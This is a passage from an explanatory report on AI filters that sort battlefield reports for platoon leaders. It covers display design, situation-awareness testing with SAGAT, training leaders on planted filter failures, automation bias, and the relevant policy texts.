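A leader notices when a bad filter rule wastes her time by adding reports to the screen, but not when one hides reports. So it makes sense to let a lieutenant use one tap to create a rule that adds reports during a fight, but to require a second person, such as the platoon sergeant, to approve one that hides any. Rules should also expire, because one that made sense at dawn may be wrong by noon, after the company commander has sent a third Javelin team.

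The leader could also lower the filter's threshold for reports about one direction. If 25 of the platoon's 100 daily reports in the earlier example are unimportant ones about the north, raising the false alarm rate there from 2 to 10 per cent would give her two more useless messages a day, which take 30 seconds to read. That is very little extra reading if recall in the north rises from 95 to 99 per cent. Making the same change in every direction would add about four times as many useless messages, mostly about ground she isn't worried about.

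A lower threshold may still miss the noise report, because the filter scored it far too low. A rule that always passes certain reports, whatever their score, could catch it. At the junction, the noise report was the only enemy report from a person. If all such reports had to pass, she would have read thirteen messages instead of twelve, and the filter's recall would have risen from 75 to 100 per cent.

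The rule adds so little reading there because soldiers send far fewer reports than drones do. Soldiers send more in a heavy fight, but if her neighbours sent 12 such reports an hour, reading them would take her three minutes of each hour, which is probably still worth it. A rule that let through every drone detection would again give her more reports than she could read, which is the problem the filter was meant to solve.

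A count of 28 withheld items is almost useless to the leader on its own, because she already knew that the filter withholds most things, and reading a random sample is hopeless for the reasons given earlier. The count becomes useful when the software sorts the items by subject into 27 about supplies, radio checks and friendly positions, and one about the enemy. She can open that one in a few seconds. It should also be easier for software to recognise that a message mentions an enemy engine than to judge how much the engine matters, so the sorting could be right even when the score is wrong.

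Warnings are the easiest control to add, but also the easiest to ignore. Kahn and colleagues describe how the driver in the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars and sent them an update with more prominent alerts, and regulators opened an investigation into that update four months later. The update could also suspend Autopilot for a driver who repeatedly failed to pay attention. An army could hardly suspend the filter for a lieutenant in contact with the enemy, because she would suddenly have all forty messages to read.

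The same brief compares Airbus and Boeing cockpit designs and concludes that neither approach is perfect, but that each has to be consistent and clear to its users. A filter's red border or grey symbol should therefore keep its meaning from one version to the next. If engineers change the filter's threshold overnight, the leader should learn about it before she next relies on a quiet screen.

### An illustration: one platoon leader's screen

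The screen below is an illustration, not a tested design.

The lieutenant set up the filter in the morning. At the prompt for what would change her mind about the east, she entered "tracked engine, any direction". Her sergeant agreed to let the filter hide ammunition and water reports unless a squad fell below half its supply. These rules were set to expire at dusk.

At 14:20 she has a minute to look. The map shows the drone's detection on the east road as a circle 200 metres in radius, because the drone can't place it more exactly. Grey hatching north of the platoon marks ground that no sensor or soldier is watching. A second symbol, at the edge of the wood, is labelled "heard, not seen, neighbouring platoon, 14:12". The ring around it extends two kilometres, which is how far a vehicle could have gone since then. The map still shows the friendly positions she doesn't need, but faintly.

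The list beside the map shows the two enemy reports first, then the eleven other messages that passed the filter. A line at the bottom reads "27 withheld: supplies, radio checks, friendly positions". The software's recommendation is ready but hidden until the leader presses a button, and there is no compulsory wait.

She reads the two enemy reports in 30 seconds, which leaves another 30 to call the neighbouring platoon and ask whether the engine is getting louder. If it is, she moves one Javelin team north. If she presses the button first and reads "keep both teams east", the hatching shows her that the software has no coverage of the ground it discounts.

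Experiments with Navy users at consoles support the dimming, and experiments with people choosing lunch give some support to putting the recommendation behind a button. The other features, including the ring, the hatching and the sorted count, are based only on reasoning. The display also depends on somebody having sent the noise report as a message. If the neighbouring platoon reported it to the company by voice and nobody typed it in, the line at the bottom will list nothing about the enemy. Her only reasons to pick up the radio would then be the hatching and a note that the neighbours last called at 13:30.

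## How can a unit train and test leaders who use a filter?

A unit can test a leader by running an exercise in which her filter hides an important report, then pausing it to ask her what is going on. Asking whether she feels well informed isn't enough, because she may feel just as sure when she is missing something. The exercise can also train her, since people who have seen a machine fail during training tend to miss less afterwards.

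Armies often require that a new system maintain or improve situational awareness. Mantua (2023) writes in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* that testers have no single standard way to measure it. Reports of improved awareness from two programmes may therefore refer to quite different things.

### Stopping the exercise to ask questions

The most widely used objective method is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Testers halt a simulated mission without warning, blank the screens and ask the leader about the situation. They compare her answers with what was true in the simulation at that moment. Testers ask about all three levels of awareness, for example where the enemy is, which enemy element is the greatest threat and what the enemy will do in the next five minutes.

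In *Measures of Platoon Leader Situation Awareness in Virtual Decision-Making Exercises*, Strater, Endsley and colleagues (2001) tried the method on 14 US Army officers, all but one of them infantry. Seven were captains who had led platoons, and the other seven were lieutenants who hadn't. Each officer led a simulated platoon in a small European-style town, with other people playing his squad leaders and company commander. The testers stopped an attack and a defence three times each, for up to four minutes at a time. During each stop, the officer first marked friendly troops, enemies and civilians on a map, then answered up to 12 more questions in random order.

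The captains were better at locating the enemy and their own platoon, and at identifying the strongest enemy position and the greatest threat. The lieutenants did better on one question, which asked for the strongest friendly position. New leaders may therefore pay more attention to their own side. If so, a filter that learns from what a new lieutenant opens could rank enemy reports too low.

These results are fragile because the groups were small. The researchers compared the two groups on 16 scores, so they could expect about one difference by chance, and they found five. The simulated enemy also had no exact position in the computer, so the scorers worked from the script and gave officers the benefit of the doubt. None of the officers used an AI filter.

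Anyone testing a filter should score each question separately, because a total can hide differences. In the study, the overall score showed no difference between captains and lieutenants, even though they differed on individual questions. A filter could likewise improve a leader's knowledge of her own squads and worsen her knowledge of the enemy, leaving her total unchanged.

A test also has to include moments when the usual answer is wrong. Officers knew their casualties better in the defence than in the attack, but in the defence nobody was hurt until at least the third halt, so until then anyone who assumed "none" was right. A lieutenant with a quiet screen will likewise say that nothing is happening in the north, and on most days she will be right.

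### Why confidence is no substitute for a score

The officers also rated their own awareness from 1 to 5 after each mission, and the captains' ratings did not differ significantly from the lieutenants'. Strater and colleagues explain that people rating themselves may not know what they have missed, such as an enemy waiting over the next hill. Leaders have the same problem when a filter withholds a report they don't know exists.

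A leader's confidence is still worth recording because it affects what she does. A leader who wrongly believes the north is empty may call the neighbouring platoon if she has doubts, but she won't if she is sure. Testers could ask how certain she is of each answer and look for wrong answers she was sure of.

### Limits of the method

*Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of 14 earlier reviews, found more evidence for SAGAT than for any other measure. In 64 studies that used it as intended, it detected the expected difference in awareness 94 per cent of the time. But the evidence for its validity comes from reviews by Endsley, who invented the method. Those reviews cover more than 200 studies by many researchers, which reduces the risk of bias but doesn't remove it.

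The questions may also change the awareness they measure. A leader asked where the enemy might be could start thinking about the north for the first time. Studies have found that the halts don't harm performance or add to workload, but according to the review, it is still unclear whether they alter awareness.

A good score doesn't guarantee a good decision either. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combined 87 studies, found only a moderate link between awareness and performance. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2022) describe concerns that awareness may not capture enough of the thinking behind performance. So testers should also record what the leader did, including which reports she opened, whom she called and when she moved her missile teams.

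Halting to ask questions works well in a simulator but badly in a field exercise, where a hundred soldiers would have to stand still for four minutes. *Use of Immersive Virtual Environments for Measuring and Training Situation Awareness*, by Lampton, Riley and colleagues, describes a way to avoid this by disguising the questions as normal radio traffic. For example, the company commander might ask the lieutenant what worries her most. She can look at her screen before she answers, so this tests her and the filter together, which is often what the army wants.

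Observers can also rate how a leader gathers and passes on information. In Matthews's *Assessing Situation Awareness in Field Training Exercises*, the Army's exercise observers found such a rating scale relevant and easy to use. But the only rater in the 2001 study knew which officers were experienced, which may have influenced his scores. Seeing a leader use an expensive new filter could bias an observer in the same way, so someone who doesn't know who had the filter should score the written answers.

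### An illustration: one trial at the road junction

The trial below is hypothetical, and all its results are assumed. It uses the mission at the junction, where the neighbouring platoon hears an engine in the north at 14:12 and a vehicle arrives 20 minutes later. Testers match platoons by their leaders' experience and randomly assign them to three groups. The first group has no filter, and the platoon sergeant passes on what he thinks matters. The second has a filter that lets the report of the engine through. In the third, the testers set the filter to withhold that report.

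The testers stop every platoon at 14:25 and 14:35, and half the platoons at 14:10 as well, without telling the leaders the times in advance. The 14:10 halt measures awareness before the noise report, the 14:25 halt shows whether the leader expects anything from the north, and the 14:35 halt shows how quickly she recovers once the vehicle is in view. By comparing the two groups, the testers can check whether the questions at 14:10 prompted leaders to look north.

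Testers should include a question about which ground nobody is watching, and should allow "don't know" as an answer. A leader whose filter withheld the noise report can't be expected to mark an engine on the map. But she can know that she has no information about the north, which is much safer than believing it is clear.

| Group | Assumed share of leaders who expect a threat from the north at 14:25 |
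|---|---|
| No filter, sergeant passes on reports | 50% |
| Filter lets the noise report through | 80% |
| Filter withholds the noise report | 10% |

To judge the filter, the testers must combine these results with its recall. If r is the filter's recall for reports of this kind, the share of leaders who expect the threat is 80r + 10(1 − r) per cent. This is higher than the 50 per cent without a filter if r is above 57 per cent. At 95 per cent recall, about 77 per cent of leaders would expect the threat. But a filter that helps on open ground could do harm beside a wood, where people may hear vehicles but not see them. If recall for such vehicles is only 30 per cent, 31 per cent of leaders would expect the threat, and they would do better with their sergeants than with the filter.

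A trial like this would need about 40 platoons in each of its two groups to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 80 per cent. Three brigades couldn't supply that many if each has 25 platoons, as in the earlier example. Detecting the fall from 50 to 10 per cent would take only about 20 platoons in each group. Testers could therefore find a severe problem during two brigades' rotations at a training centre, but they couldn't settle how much the filter helps. Simulators would make larger trials affordable.

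The testers should then repeat the trial with leaders who have slept very little, and again with a network that fails at 14:15 and leaves only voice radio. Each repeat needs a new mission, because everyone will remember the north. The testers should also vary the order of missions between platoons. In the 2001 study the attack always came before the defence, so the researchers couldn't fully separate the effect of the mission from that of practice.

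Testers should never withhold a real safety message, such as a call to cease fire or a report of an injured soldier. After the test, they should also tell the leaders what the filter hid so that the leaders can learn from it.

### Letting leaders experience the filter's failures

People guard against software mistakes better when they have experienced those mistakes than when they have only been warned about them. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with a computer that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some of them experienced faults that the computer missed, while the others were only told that failures might occur. Those who experienced the misses monitored the process more carefully for missing alarms and made fewer errors of omission. But they were no better at checking the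 computer's diagnoses and made just as many errors of commission.

Failure training therefore seems to work mainly against the kind of failure people have experienced. A unit that wants its leaders to be wary of both missing reports and bad recommendations should include both in its exercises.

The benefit may be smaller for a filter that withholds reports, because a wary lieutenant still can't find the missing report on her screen. The exercise must also teach her how to check for missing reports, such as by calling each neighbouring platoon every half hour even if the map shows no activity.

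Ordinary exercises won't produce enough filter failures. As the earlier arithmetic showed, a filter with 95 per cent recall can easily go two weeks without missing anything important to one platoon, so instructors have to plant misses and reveal them afterwards.

Instructors can also plant too many misses. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, found that an aid's failures influenced people more than good experiences with it. If a leader sees three planted misses among ten important reports, she may conclude that the filter misses 30 per cent, when the true figure is 5. She could then ignore a useful tool. Instructors should tell her which misses they planted and how often the filter fails on its own in that terrain.

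Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, is more pessimistic. It concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that simple practice cannot overcome complacency. These conclusions are compatible with the results of the failure experiment, which Manzey also worked on. The experiment's training reduced one kind of error without eliminating it, and practice with planted failures is very different from ordinary practice with a machine that works. An army should therefore expect training to reduce missed reports, but it shouldn't accept a worse filter on the assumption that trained leaders will make up for it.

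### Making leaders accountable for accuracy

Holding people accountable helped in one experiment but not in another. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that people made fewer errors of omission and commission when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. As described earlier, the same approach had no significant effect on professional pilots. Pilots, like most lieutenants, probably feel accountable already.

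What a unit holds its leaders accountable for may matter more than whether it holds them accountable at all. If the company commander praises whoever reports first, leaders will have a reason to skip checks such as a call to the neighbouring platoon. In the review after an exercise, he could instead ask each leader what she checked, what she left unchecked and why. That would reward sensible checks even when they find nothing, as most will.

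### Drills without the filter

Leaders also need practice with the filter switched off. Michael Brode, in a 2025 thesis summarised in Air University's *Human-Machine Teaming and the Human-Technology Interface*, argues that people who use automation to manage a battle should train both with and without it, so that they understand what the system can do, know when to override it and can carry on if it fails. Writing for the Modern War Institute, Hay makes a similar case, comparing such drills to the map-and-compass practice that units do in case satellite navigation fails.

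Two kinds of drill are useful. A new lieutenant can run a mission planned without the filter, which teaches her to sort reports herself, a skill she may never have learned. She can also run one where the filter suddenly fails, so that she learns to take over with forty unread messages and an incomplete picture. New leaders probably need the planned drills without the filter first, because they can't practice taking over until they know how to sort reports. The battalion staff should lose its filter in some drills too, since much of what reaches a platoon has already passed through the staff's software.

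A leader also has to know the filter exists. The Air University page summarises a paper by Shannon Beers on the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software could push the aircraft's nose down because of a single faulty sensor. According to Beers, Boeing deliberately left the system out of the flight manuals, so pilots faced commands and warnings that nobody had trained them to understand or override. Similarly, a lieutenant who has never heard of the division's filter can't ask what it might have removed.

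### Testing at the combat training centres

Hay argues that the Army must study soldiers and AI at its combat training centres before fielding the systems widely. He cites the M16 rifle, which jammed in firefights in Vietnam after troops received it with little training and no cleaning kits. He wants experiments that vary fatigue, stress and tempo and compare ways of presenting the AI's output, such as confidence scores, ranked lists and coloured indicators. He also suggests adding AI to MASTR-E, an existing Army study of human performance.

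Hay's best point is that the Army sets operating limits for its tanks but doesn't know the equivalent limits for a leader working with AI. If tests showed that leaders catch most planted misses after a night's sleep but hardly any after 36 hours awake, a commander could require a second person to check the filter once a leader has been awake that long. But Hay presents the effect of sleep loss only as a possibility. A leader who knows she is tired might even check more, which is a good reason to run the experiment.

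Colonel Bell's rotation at Fort Polk would have been a suitable setting if it had also had planted reports, a comparison group and someone to ask the questions.

### What official texts require

Under the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, states should train the people who use or approve military AI so that they "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems" (quoted in Kahn and colleagues) and can reduce the risk of automation bias. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by October 2024.

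This wording covers military AI in general, so it applies to a filter that does not select targets. But the declaration is a political commitment, not a treaty, and the provision sets no standard for the training, so a state could claim to meet it with a one-hour slide presentation.

The United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons have a narrower subject. In its provisional text of May 2025, the group of government experts negotiating under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons tells states to "implement measures to detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Because the text is about weapons, a lieutenant's filter would probably fall outside it, while a model that nominates targets for a division comes much closer to being covered.

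American policy also focuses on the use of force. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2023 Defense Department policy as a way to ensure human oversight of it. A lieutenant who decides whether to fire provides that oversight, even if her filter has withheld relevant reports. But a filter that drops a report of children in a convoy can help cause a wrongful attack even though it doesn't select targets. If the rules for weapons don't cover such a filter, the unit's own tests and procedures have to address the risk.

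### When the unit orders too much trust

A bad procedure can undo good training. Kahn and colleagues regard uncritical use of AI mainly as human error, except where standard procedures require people to carry out its recommendations without thinking. The West Point cadets rarely followed wrong advice, but nobody had ordered them to follow it. The Patriot crews of 2003, by contrast, were working under guidance that made automatic engagement the default.

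Concern for their careers can affect leaders in the same way as written orders. Hay points out that a commander who trusts his own judgment and gets it wrong may look reckless, while one who follows the AI can say that he used the most advanced tool available. Suppose a leader cares only about avoiding blame. Let F be the blame for following the filter when it is wrong, and O the blame for overriding it when it is right. She will override it only if she thinks the probability that it is wrong exceeds O/(O + F). If the two kinds of blame are equal, that threshold is 50 per cent. If her superiors blame a mistaken override three times as heavily as a mistaken decision to follow the filter, the threshold rises to 75 per cent, and she could follow the filter even when she correctly judges that it is probably wrong.

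Real leaders also care about their soldiers, so the effect should be weaker than this. But a company commander can lower the threshold with little effort by treating a reasonable override as a good decision even when the filter turns out to have been right.

The unit should test its procedure along with its people. In the trial at the junction, it could order half the platoons to treat the filtered map as the true picture, and the other half to treat quiet ground as unconfirmed until a soldier or sensor has reported on it. If the first half miss the vehicle more often with the same software and training, the commander should rewrite the order before sending anyone back for more training.
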